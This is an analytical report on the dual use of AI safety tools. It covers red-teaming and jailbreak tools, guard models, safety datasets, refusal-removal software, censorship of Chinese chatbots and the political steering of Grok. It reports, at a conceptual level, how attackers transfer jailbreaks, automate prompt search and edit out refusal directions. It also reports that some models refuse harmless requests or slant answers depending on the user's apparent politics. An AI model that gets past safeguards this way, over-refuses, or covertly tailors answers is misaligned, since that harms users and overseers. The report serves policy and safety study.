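Someone who runs a red-teaming tool on another party's system without permission gets much the same results as the system's developer would. A bank, for example, could use an auditing tool to find faults to repair in a chatbot before putting it on its website, and a fraudster could later run the same tool on the public version to find ways to exploit it. Attackers can also practise as much as they like on a downloaded model, because no hosting company can close their account. HarmBench includes methods that prepare an attack on one model and then try it on another, so this practice may help them attack a hosted model too.

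Some red-teaming tools are attack models. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes training one for a range of goals, including some that involve computer code. The researchers acknowledge that red-teaming methods "inherently have dual use risks", but believe that, on balance, access to them helps developers release less vulnerable systems. They didn't measure how much the tool would help attackers or developers.

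### Why defenders need harmful text

A guard model learns to recognise harmful text from examples that someone has to produce. For *WildGuard* (2024), researchers generated harmful prompts on many subjects, disguised some of them with the WildTeaming tool and added prompts from Anthropic's published red-teaming data. They also generated harmless prompts that look dangerous, to teach the guard the difference. CHILLGuard's developers, as described earlier, used an uncensored model to generate examples.

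Developers also need shared data to check their work, because nobody could compare their guard models if each company used only private tests. *Granite Guardian* (2024) evaluated IBM's guard model on 3,021 examples from BeaverTails and 1,000 pairs of answers from Safe RLHF.

The WildJailbreak paper tested how much open safety data helps a chat model by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on general conversations with the refusals removed, then repeating the training with different safety data added.

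| Safety data added | Complied with direct harmful requests | Complied with disguised harmful requests | Refused disguised harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Older public safety data | 66.0% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful requests only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |

The figures for disguised requests probably overstate how well WildJailbreak works, because its makers produced the test and training prompts in the same way. The result for direct requests is more convincing because those requests came from HarmBench. The researchers suspect that the older data failed because it included ranked pairs, and the better of two answers can still be a bad one to copy. A list of dangerous requests isn't enough, since a model trained only to refuse them also refused more than half of the harmless ones (last row).

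Large companies can produce their own safety training data. According to the paper that introduced WildJailbreak in 2024, leading developers kept this data private even when they published their models' weights. Small developers could therefore copy a model without getting the examples that had made it safe.

Institutions in North America, Europe and other rich regions created most open datasets, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), and harms to groups missing from the prompts, such as migrants, may go unexamined.

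### Choosing which parts to release

Leaving harmful answers out of a published set of requests does little to hinder defenders who are training a chat model. WildJailbreak produced its large safety gains with refusals alone. The omission does hinder defenders who are training a guard to check replies, because the training data must include harmful replies as well as harmless ones.

The case for withholding answers is stronger when the requests are specific. One of HarmBench's makers spent ten minutes searching Google for answers to 20 requests from each of three lists. The searches found answers to 55% and 50% of the requests from two older lists, but to none of the 20 HarmBench requests, which came with background text. A good answer to one of the HarmBench requests would therefore give an attacker something that a quick search doesn't.

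In *Forbidden Science*, Noever and McKee (2025) published 512 science questions, 86% of them about controlled substances, together with the answers and reasoning of four chat models. They did this so that others could check whether the models were refusing legitimate questions, which is difficult without the replies. In the examples they discuss, a public chemical database gave more detail than the models did. That is a reasonable defence of publishing answers from the models of the time, but it wouldn't necessarily justify publishing answers from much more capable ones.

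Developers can also withhold the most dangerous material. Mazeika and colleagues removed details from HarmBench that could have helped a malicious user. For tests of whether a model reproduces copyrighted books or lyrics, they released only hashes, which are digital fingerprints that can confirm a match but can't be turned back into the text. Hashes wouldn't work for weapons instructions, which a model can word in many ways. *AutoRed* (2025), which describes a tool for generating adversarial prompts, filters illegal and highly sensitive content out of its released data and asks users to accept a use policy. Withholding material leaves small developers with the fewest examples in the areas where missing a harmful request could do the most damage.

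A developer can also publish a trained classifier and keep the data private, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard. Users get a working filter without a file of harmful text, but they can't inspect the labels or correct them for another country, and mistakes are harder to trace. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, for example, warns that its harmfulness classifier can flag repetitive or garbled text as harmful.

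Classifiers are also dual-use, since a program that recognises harmful text can collect it as easily as block it. The WildJailbreak team used Llama Guard to find user prompts that had drawn harmful replies from a lightly protected model. The team wanted those prompts for safety research, but an attacker could use a guard model to sort successful jailbreaks from failed ones.

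## Whether steerability can favour safety over censorship

At least in laboratory tests, methods for making models safer also work for people with other aims. Ball and Hackemann argue that this follows from what alignment is. Every alignment method needs somebody to supply the intentions a model should follow, for example as ratings, written principles or example answers. The method then brings the model's behaviour closer to those intentions, whether or not they are good. A more effective method therefore helps a censor as much as a safety team.

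Cyberey and Evans hold that whether a restriction counts as safety or censorship depends on the values of the person judging it. Ball and Hackemann make a weaker claim, since they think some uses are misuse even under the strictest definition. They also don't want alignment research to stop. They cite reported suicides linked to badly aligned chatbots and expect criminals and terrorists to benefit from models without safeguards.

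### Three stages of control

Ball and Hackemann consider two kinds of principal that could misuse alignment on a large scale, governments and the companies that train large general models. The companies control every stage of the process. Governments mostly have to work through them, but can compel them by law. The table gives Ball and Hackemann's ratings of what each stage requires.

| | Filtering the training data | Post-training | Control while the model runs |
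|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pre-training process | Model weights | The running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

The easiest controls are also the most superficial in their effect on the model, but users of a hosted service may not notice the difference between these and deeper controls. *Financial Times* journalists watched Yi-large, a Chinese model, replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal. The model could evidently write the criticism, but a user who didn't read it before it disappeared learned no more than if the model had been unable to write it.

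Open release changes some of these ratings. If a model's weights are public, a government can retrain it without persuading the developer, which seems to be how DeepSeek-R1-Safe was made. Classifiers take more resources to develop than to run, so a censor who uses an open guard model avoids most of the development work.

### Neutral methods, unequal effects

Ball and Hackemann make a strong case that the methods are neutral. The effects of the methods may not be, because they depend on who has power over whom and how many mistakes each side can tolerate.

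Guards and software that removes refusals both work for anyone who uses them, but they shift power in opposite directions. Publishing better guards mainly strengthens whoever runs a service, while refusal-removal software strengthens anyone with a copy of the model's weights, who may be a dissident or a fraudster.

A censor can tolerate more false positives than a company that fears losing customers, so the same guard model can be good enough for censorship before it is good enough for moderation.

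A large state can also spread its rules beyond its borders. Ball and Hackemann expect some companies to avoid the cost of a separate model for each region by applying the strictest country's rules to everyone. A small country or a group of activists could use the same alignment methods, but neither has a market large enough to make companies apply its rules to everyone.

### Two tests for misuse

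Ball and Hackemann's human-rights test is easy to apply in some cases and hard in others. The same is true of their private-interest test, which depends on whether users can see and contest decisions that serve a few powerful actors.

Refusing to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings clearly fails the human-rights test. The information is historical, it endangers nobody, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the right to seek it. The refusals arguably also fail the private-interest test, since they protect a ruling party's reputation and Chinese users have little chance of contesting them.

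A national hate-speech law is harder to judge. Suppose a country bans incitement to hatred against religious groups, and a company adds the ban to its guard model's policy. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires its members to prohibit this kind of incitement, so the rule can pass the human-rights test. But a guard that matches keywords might also block a historian's questions about religious propaganda, which the law allows. The test therefore has to cover both the rule's wording and what the guard blocks. The law also does fairly well on the private-interest test if a parliament debated it and courts can review it, although users may never learn how the guard applies it.

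### The changes to Grok

Ball and Hackemann's main example of an owner who used alignment to promote his own politics is Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt that had bypassed its review process, according to Neowin, and began publishing Grok's prompts.

A month later, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. PolitiFact reports that in early July xAI instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then called electing more Democrats "detrimental". After Grok also praised Hitler, xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction.

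The *New York Times* measured the shift by asking Grok the same 41 political questions under system prompts from different dates, as summarised in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A version for businesses that ran without these prompts gave much more neutral answers, which is good evidence that the prompts caused the slant.

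Grok doesn't clearly fail the human-rights test, because it kept answering questions and its users could easily find other views. The private-interest test fits better, since one owner had changed answers he disliked. But xAI was publishing its prompts by then, so users had some chance to see what it was doing. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the published history, which xAI updated by hand, was missing a sentence that xAI blamed for the antisemitic replies.

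It's also unclear how far the slant serves Musk's interests. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians in the online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes with those on Wikipedia. They used a classifier that estimates whether a sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals. About nine in ten Republican biographies read as more conservative than Wikipedia's, but only about half of the Democratic ones did. For politicians with a voting record in Congress, the text's apparent conservatism rose about twice as steeply with the politician's own as it did on Wikipedia. Very liberal and very conservative politicians therefore both got biographies that leaned further towards their own side than Wikipedia's did.

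Koch and Posztos then looked at races in which Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000. The biographies of 27 Republicans in these races shifted right by 0.172 on their scale, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races. The difference is well within the margin of error. With such small groups, the study could still have missed modest favouritism, and the classifier can't distinguish text that takes a politician's side from text that only describes the politician's positions.

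Models can also lean strongly without any known instruction from their owner. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American races, three times each, and told them not to hedge. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives the counts:

| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in total | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 375 | 313 |
| Chose a Republican or Democrat | 1,038 | 1,111 |
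| Favoured party among those choices | Republican, 91.7% | Democratic, 97.4% |

The chat apps refused the same question. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the developer interface doesn't reflect what ChatGPT users see. The leans also depended on the set-up, and when Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the races. The study doesn't show whether anybody intended either lean, so a slanted answer is weak evidence of misuse without something like the *Times*'s comparison of prompts.

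The political positions a model expresses can also depend on who is asking. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants, in which the user first revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk. On abortion, OpenAI's assistant agreed with users whatever their politics, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Anthropic's Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never with anyone else. Grok 4.3 accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers, whereas the older Grok 3 had accommodated both. A test that asked each question once, without an identity, would have missed most of these differences.

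The Grok case shows that owners steer their models politically, but it provides little evidence about open safety tools. xAI used a system prompt, which it could have written without any published safety research.

### Pressure from democratic governments

Ball and Hackemann also describe how the Trump administration has pressured American companies, for example to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and to be neutral tools that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

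That December, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to put the principles into new contracts and to get basic documents from vendors, including their rules on acceptable use. Agencies can also ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and any changes made to comply with another government's regulations. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. Models under a free open-source licence are exempt, although agencies should check them before use. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it.

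These disclosures could expose political filtering, including Chinese rules left in a model that an American vendor has adapted. But the disclosures go to the agency, so the public may never see them. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

Officials have since proposed a broad restriction and then narrowed it. In June 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, proposed a contract clause against embedding ideological judgments. Venable (2026) quotes a draft that listed training data selection, fine-tuning and system prompts among the forbidden means, which covers all three stages in Ball and Hackemann's table. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final version dropped most of this language after industry criticism.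 Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using a model at any time. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause took effect on 19 October and overrides conflicting terms of service.

The Pentagon took a firmer line the next day in a memo that called compliance with the White House rules mandatory and supplied model contract language for enforcing them (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

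The American rules are much narrower than China's. They cover only what the government buys, so a company can still sell the public a model that breaks them. They also ban slants without listing forbidden subjects. Their weakness is that officials decide what counts as ideological, and the order names only one example, a cause associated with the president's opponents. A company that doesn't want to maintain two versions might adjust its public model to keep its government customers. That would be a milder form of the effect Ball and Hackemann describe for the Chinese market, but nobody appears to have measured whether this has happened.

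### Bans, courts and users' choices

Alignment methods can be useful to a censor even if it can ban models outright. Some people would consider Ball and Hackemann's warning exaggerated because bans are a simpler means of control, but a government that shuts out foreign models and still wants its citizens to use AI needs domestic models that follow its rules. China, where Western chatbots aren't available, uses both bans and alignment methods.

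Courts are a more serious restraint. Ball and Hackemann think the US constitution would probably stop the government from ordering companies to censor their models. But the same First Amendment right may also protect a company like xAI if its owner slants its model. In Europe, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act prohibit some kinds of manipulation.

Governments can also use their purchases to pressure developers. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared Claude a supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one that September. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation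 Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to the refused contract terms, not to Anthropic's speech. The case wasn't about political content, but it suggests that constitutional protection for speech may not help a developer in a contract dispute with the government.

Users can also switch to another model. Ball and Hackemann favour this, arguing that no single model can be fully neutral and that a variety of models is the best substitute, as with newspapers. But a newspaper prints the same article for every reader, so critics can point to its slant. Timoneda's results suggest that two users of the same assistant may get different treatment without knowing it. Switching also helps least where a government has removed the alternatives.

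A libertarian objection treats safety filters as a form of censorship and jailbreaks as a kind of "freedom insurance", like the virtual private networks (VPNs) that let people get around internet controls. The comparison is partly apt, because rewording a prompt often gets past Chinese models' political refusals. But a VPN mostly gives access to things that other people have published, while a jailbroken model can write new malware or adapt instructions to a criminal's needs.

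### Features that could restrict the principal

A developer who accepts that alignment methods are neutral could still try to build a tool that is harder to use for censorship. The table lists five possible features and who could remove each one once the tool is openly released.

| Feature | How it would hinder a censor | Who could remove it from an open copy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed categories | The guard ignores new rules given to it while it runs | Anyone able to fine-tune it on labelled examples |
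| Refusal to apply certain policies | The guard won't enforce a ban on criticising rulers | Anyone able to fine-tune it or edit its refusal direction |
| Published rules | Users can see what the operator has banned | The operator, by publishing nothing or a false version |
| Logs | Auditors can check what the guard blocked | The operator, by switching off or editing the records |
| Appeals | Users can get wrong decisions reversed | The operator, by not employing anyone to hear them |

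Fixed categories make misuse harder but don't prevent it. A censor couldn't redirect a guard model with fixed categories just by writing new instructions, but could probably retrain it with about as little effort as it took to turn Llama Guard into TWGuard. That would take perhaps a few weeks of labelling and training, rather than an afternoon of writing. Fixed categories also make it harder for a small forum to add a rule against a new kind of scam.

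Guards that refuse repressive policies would need a way to recognise them. A guard could easily refuse a policy that openly bans criticism of the president. A careful censor would instead ask it to flag "false accusations against officials", or posts that name Governor Marsh along with a time and a place. The first rule could come from an ordinary defamation policy. The second might be written by a journalist collecting announcements of protests or by a police force looking for organisers, and the guard can't tell which because it sees only the text of the policy.

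The developer would also have to decide which policies count as repressive, so the tool would enforce the developer's values as well as the user's. People who distrust American companies might not consider that an improvement. Users could probably also remove the restriction easily, since none of the open-weight models in *TamperBench* kept its refusals under the strongest attacks.

Published rules, logs and appeals depend on the organisation running the model. A developer can supply software for all three, but the weights work just as well without it. Even a willing operator can publish its rules badly, as xAI did by updating its public prompts by hand. Willison suggests updating the public copy automatically with each new prompt, which would prevent accidental omissions but wouldn't stop a company from bypassing the system. An appeal channel can also be minimal. Under the American procurement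 rules, Vought's memo requires vendors to give users a way to report biased answers, but a general inbox is enough.

Logs can also harm the people they are meant to protect. If a record is detailed enough for an auditor to check why the guard blocked a message, the police may be able to use it to identify the writer. A service could instead keep only the number of messages blocked under each rule. Those totals would show a sudden rise in blocked political messages without identifying anyone, but an auditor couldn't use them to examine individual mistakes.

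Leaving an ability out of a tool is a more lasting safeguard than restricting access to it. A small classifier trained only to recognise instructions for making chemical weapons has probably learned very little about politics, so it contains no political filter for a censor to use. A censor could still train it on political examples, but would do better to start with a general model such as Qwen3, as CHILLGuard's developers did, so the narrow tool offers almost nothing new. However, developers would need a separate tool for each danger, and this approach would not work well for subjects such as harassment and misinformation, which overlap too much with ordinary speech.

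Outsiders can also test a censor's product without relying on any feature inside it. Ball and Hackemann want independent auditors to have access to training methods and data, but they concede that this fails when the state is the malicious actor. They therefore call for standard tests of political bias and missing information that cover many countries and need only a model's answers. Such tests would work on a modified copy as well as on the original. Testers would have to vary the user's apparent identity, as Timoneda did, to catch unequal treatment. To defeat the tests, an operator would have to recognise the testers' accounts or questions and answer them differently.

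## What open tools add to what censors and attackers already have

Marginal uplift is what a tool adds to what its user could already do without it. The gain can be in accuracy, or in time, money or skill saved:

marginal uplift = result with the tool − result with the user's best alternative

How much an open tool adds depends heavily on what the censor or attacker would otherwise use. When Yu and colleagues retrained Nvidia's NemoGuard on data labelled under Chinese rules, its F1 score on ChineseSafe rose from 44.3 to 68.4, a gain of 24.1 points. But a Chinese censor without NemoGuard would use a Chinese guard, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard reached 69.1 after the same training, so choosing NemoGuard would leave that censor 0.7 points worse off. Somebody whose only alternative was a list of banned words might gain a great deal.

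### What Chinese censors already have

*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes how reviewers at Chinese government agencies and technology companies used to find and delete political material by hand. By 2023 China had 1.05 billion internet users, far too many for manual review, and large platforms such as WeChat and Weibo had turned to software that scans text, pictures and video as people post them.

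Existing censorship software can react quickly to a new subject. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, says that one WeChat user then sent a colleague a private joke about immortality, which never arrived. Another user tried sending the same phrase, and it didn't arrive either. This evidence comes from two users, but both incidents happened before OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, whose main advantage is speed on new subjects.

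Smaller Chinese companies can buy this kind of filtering. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell AI censorship platforms to other organisations. The law makes every platform responsible for its own content, so the market for these products is large, and competition makes them cheaper and better. A free foreign guard would save a company the fee, but the company would have to adapt it to Chinese rules and keep it up to date.

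Building a basic censorship classifier doesn't require a safety tool either. *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (2025), from New York University, used public data showing which Weibo posts had disappeared. Its best predictor was a fine-tuned version of BERT, a general language model that Google released in 2018.

### The dataset on an open server

A leak in early 2025 showed that somebody in China was already using language models to sort political content. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found the data on an unsecured server. Global Voices, an international news site, reports that the data totaled 300 gigabytes and contained 133,000 items.

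China Media Project (2025), a research group, analysed a small part of the data and found news articles and opinion pieces, mostly published between February and December 2024. Each came with the same instruction, which told a language model to act as a meticulous annotator for "public sentiment management" and assign the article to one of 38 categories. Many categories were mundane, such as culture and sports. The three with the highest priority were military affairs, social developments and current affairs. Social developments included emergencies and disputes over people's livelihoods, and one article in the data advised families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge. The only specific example in the 38 categories was Taiwan's political situation.

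The stated purpose was to filter information for "public opinion monitoring", an industry that tracks online discussion for local governments and companies. The model had to sort articles by subject, regardless of accuracy or political stance, so a bulletin about goodwill between Chinese and Indian soldiers counted as military news, as did a warning about North Korea. The data therefore shows how somebody chose what to monitor, but not that anyone deleted an article because of its label, although some of the articles have since disappeared from the internet.

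The owner is also unknown. The server had links to Baidu, but China Media Project couldn't confirm that Baidu had produced the data or determine whether a company or a regulator had drawn up the categories. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at Berkeley, told reporters that a model trained on such instructions would make state control of information much more efficient and precise. He was judging what the method could do, since the leak contains no known record of how well it worked.

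The set-up closely resembles a policy-configurable guard, with written categories, a text to judge and a label that other software can read. When China Media Project pasted the instruction and an article into Baidu's Ernie Bot, the bot returned a category in the required format. Most of the articles predate gpt-oss-safeguard by at least ten months, so Chinese organisations evidently didn't have to wait for a Western guard model to try this.

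### How Chinese chat services block answers

A study from the University of Michigan and Berkeley, *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026), examined how Chinese companies censor their own chatbots. The researchers wrote 80 sensitive questions with help from three experts on Chinese information controls. In March 2025, they put each question to five services five times each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, for a total of 1,200 requests per service. They recorded both what appeared in the browser and what the server sent, so they could distinguish a block by a filter outside the model from a refusal by the model itself.

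The table shows how many of the 80 questions each service's filters blocked at least once.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Doubao's low numbers don't mean that it answered freely, because the study didn't count refusals or slanted answers that came from the model itself.

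Filters checked the user's question and the model's answer, and in three of the services they also ran after a web search. At the question stage, four services blocked the same questions all five times, including what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and what "May 35th" means, so the filters covered at least one well-known code word. Each question blocked at this stage contained a combination of keywords that triggered the filter.

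The filters that checked answers were inconsistent, because a model words its answer differently each time. Of the 349 cases in which a filter blocked an answer at least once in five tries, it blocked all five in only 29. DeepSeek often blocked answers to "Who is the leader of China?", apparently because they contained Xi Jinping's name. The services also tended to send much of an answer to the user's computer before replacing it with an error message. Ablove and colleagues encountered these filters while using the services from the United States, and shorter tests in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan found the same kinds of blocking.

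Ablove and colleagues call these filters "traditional, dated", and think the companies rely on them because training a model to refuse isn't dependable enough for a strict legal duty. A good guard model could make the censorship more precise and the chatbot more useful, for example by letting through the name of the country's leader while still blocking criticism of him. But Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance are among the most capable AI developers, and they presumably use crude filters by choice, since these are fast and cheap to run and a regulator is more likely to punish a company for letting through a forbidden answer than for blocking a harmless one. Alibaba has since released Qwen3Guard, which can check an answer while the model is still writing it, so even this improvement wouldn't require a foreign tool.

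### The shortage of training data

Repression deprives censors of examples to train their classifiers on. People who fear punishment keep quiet or use coded language, so posts on a censored network contain little open dissent. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, and finds that censorship software becomes less accurate as repression increases, especially during political crises, when a government needs it most.

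*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes a test by Yang, who scored 10 million Weibo posts with a political sensitivity model from an unnamed Chinese social media company. Training on more posts from the censored network barely improved accuracy. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more openly, improved it significantly.

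Law is less convinced that foreign posts help. Coded speech on Weibo often looks nothing like political discussion on X, and Law cites simulations in which extra data didn't make up for the bias in the original data. Both accounts can be right if foreign posts improve a filter without fully correcting that bias. Hiring foreigners to write or label examples doesn't solve the problem either, since they seldom know the slang.

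Law gives this as the main reason human reviewers remain. Software does a first scan, and people decide the ambiguous cases. Ryan and colleagues reached the same conclusion from more than 100 Chinese job advertisements for content reviewers, though they expect better AI to reduce the need for human reviewers.

False alarms also create work for reviewers. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, give the example of a system that is 99% accurate and looks for something found in one case out of 10,000. Applied to a million posts, of which 100 call for a protest, it would produce:

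correct flags = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only about 1% of the flags would be right. If people check them all, the queue grows and the speed of automation is lost.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can't remove this dilemma, but this is only partly true. If the false positive rate fell to 0.01%, the same million posts would produce about 100 false alarms, which one reviewer could clear in a morning. The argument is also stronger for policing, their main subject, than for censorship, since wrongly questioning 9,999 people makes more enemies than wrongly deleting 9,999 posts.

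Open tools could ease the shortage of data. A policy-configurable guard needs few or no labelled examples, although somebody still has to notice each new code word. Language models are also trained on a good deal of uncensored Chinese text before anyone turns them into guards. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt show that ChatGPT described camps and oppression when asked about the Uyghurs in traditional characters, but only briefly mentioned "tense relations" when asked the same question in simplified characters. General models therefore already contain the knowledge a censor lacks, so a censor doesn't need a safety tool to get it.

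CHILLGuard is the clearest example of developers using open tools to make up for missing data, since much of its improvement came from disguised prompts that an uncensored model wrote. Its test scores don't show whether it would recognise newly invented codes, and the blank sheets of paper that protesters against China's Covid restrictions held up in November 2022 contained no text for it to analyse.

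Yang argues that changing the algorithms, computing power or amount of data isn't enough to solve the problem. Repeating the Weibo experiment with a policy-configurable guard would test that claim fairly directly, but nobody appears to have done so.

Law advises Chinese speakers on Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors can't collect examples of coded language there. But the Twitter posts that improved the censorship model in Yang's study were openly worded, so plain writing may supply another kind of training data that censors lack.

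### States with less technical capacity

Open tools should help a government more if it has no company like Tencent or Alibaba to call on. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that governments in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran have intervened in AI models or tried to develop their own with a political slant. These countries differ widely in what they could build alone. Russia has large technology companies with their own language models, while a smaller state might have trouble finding enough engineers and labelled data to train a classifier in its own language.

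A censoring state could now download a multilingual guard model such as Qwen3Guard. In OpenAI's test with several policies at once, guard training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by about 14 points. That gives a rough idea of the gain over a free general model, though the test wasn't about political rules.

But a guard is useful only to someone who can read the messages. In many countries people talk on foreign platforms and encrypted messaging apps, where the government cannot install a filter. It can still block those services or watch the traffic, and it can buy ready-made systems to do so. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) describes Geedge Networks, a Beijing company founded in 2018 by Fang Binxing, who is known as the father of China's Great Firewall. Its products can filter websites and apps, detect tools for getting around censorship,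 cut off the internet by region and locate individual users.

Some exported Chinese systems already include AI. According to an analysis of leaked documents by the research group InterSecLab, summarised by Law, their software scores users or traffic patterns for suspicious behaviour, and analysts then review the alerts and adjust the sensitivity. An open guard model instead judges what a text means, so a government that had bought a network system might still want one for domestic news sites, forums and chatbots.

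No public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to document a government outside China using an open guard model for political censorship. A weaker state may also need other things more than a better classifier. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women kept breaking it. When millions of people joined protests in January 2026, the government relied on live ammunition to stay in power.

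The best evidence that an open tool might fill a gap comes from inside China. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages too poorly for the state to monitor speech in them effectively. Companies have little reason to spend money on such small markets, so the state is paying for models itself, and monitoring is an explicit aim. A foreign developer who published a good guard for Uyghur would give even this very capable censor something it lacks. The same guard could also protect Uyghur speakers abroad from scams and threats.

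### What attackers could already do

People were already training refusals out of open-weight models in 2023, a year before researchers described refusal directions, so the finding mainly made removing refusals cheaper and easier.

Editing a model's refusal direction didn't obviously give attackers better results than uncensoring it by training. In the small samples that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* tested, the edited models complied with somewhat fewer harmful prompts, although the two groups started from different models.

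No published study appears to have measured how much time or money the newer method saves. To measure this fairly, researchers could give people of similar skill the same model, let only some of them use the published work, and compare the groups' hours, computing costs and success rates. They could report the results without publishing any instructions. For now, the best evidence is the sharp rise in new uncensored models after somebody automated the process in November 2025, which shows that convenience matters to their makers.

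How much removal software matters to everyone else is less clear. Suppose 1,000 people want a model without refusals and 50 of them know how to fine-tune one. The software saves those 50 some work and gives the other 950 an ability they didn't have. But as soon as one of the 50 uploads a finished model, the other 950 can download that instead. The software then matters mainly in the days after a new model comes out, or for models too obscure for anyone else to have altered.

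Safety datasets are also less useful to attackers because uncensored models already exist. Somebody who wants harmful answers has little reason to train a model on BeaverTails if a stronger uncensored one is available for free. The data would be more useful to an attacker who wants something no existing model does.

Attackers who target a hosted model can't alter its weights, so automated red-teaming tools may help them more. But a new tool may add little to older ones. An attacker who already had PAIR and needed only one working prompt gained almost nothing from WildTeaming. Some users had also found WildTeaming's tactics without a tool. An attacker who had been writing prompts by hand would probably save a lot of time.

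### Uplift by tool

In the table, "shown" means there is direct evidence of an advantage over the alternatives, "plausible" means the advantage makes sense but nobody has demonstrated it, and "doubtful" means the user seems to have an equally good alternative.

| Tool | User | Uplift | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-configurable guards | Chinese censors | Doubtful | Chinese general models can already sort text by written categories |
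| Policy-configurable guards | States with less capacity | Plausible | They need few labelled examples, but no case of such use is known |
| Western guards, retrained | Chinese censors | Doubtful | A Chinese guard did as well with the same training |
| Published alignment methods | Censors who train chat models | Plausible | Chinese developers use them, but might have devised their own |
| Steering vectors | Propagandists | Doubtful for slant, plausible for concealment | System prompts and fine-tuning also produce a slant, but are easier to expose |
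| Safety datasets | Censors | Plausible | Two open projects supplied about 70% of CHILLGuard's training samples |
| Safety datasets | Attackers | Doubtful | Finished uncensored models are free |
| Refusal directions and removal software | Attackers | Shown for convenience, doubtful for capability | Uploads rose after automation, but fine-tuning already worked |
| Red-teaming tools | Attackers on hosted models | Plausible | They automate the search for prompts, but nobody has compared them with attackers' usual methods |

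The evidence on censors is thinner partly because they don't publish what software they run. Ablove and colleagues could tell from network traffic when a service blocked an answer, but not which classifier it used, and the 133,000 items became public only because somebody left a server open. A ministry could be using a downloaded guard model today without outsiders knowing. The "doubtful" ratings for China are therefore based on the well-documented quality of its domestic alternatives, not on the lack of known cases.

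## Licences, use policies and access limits

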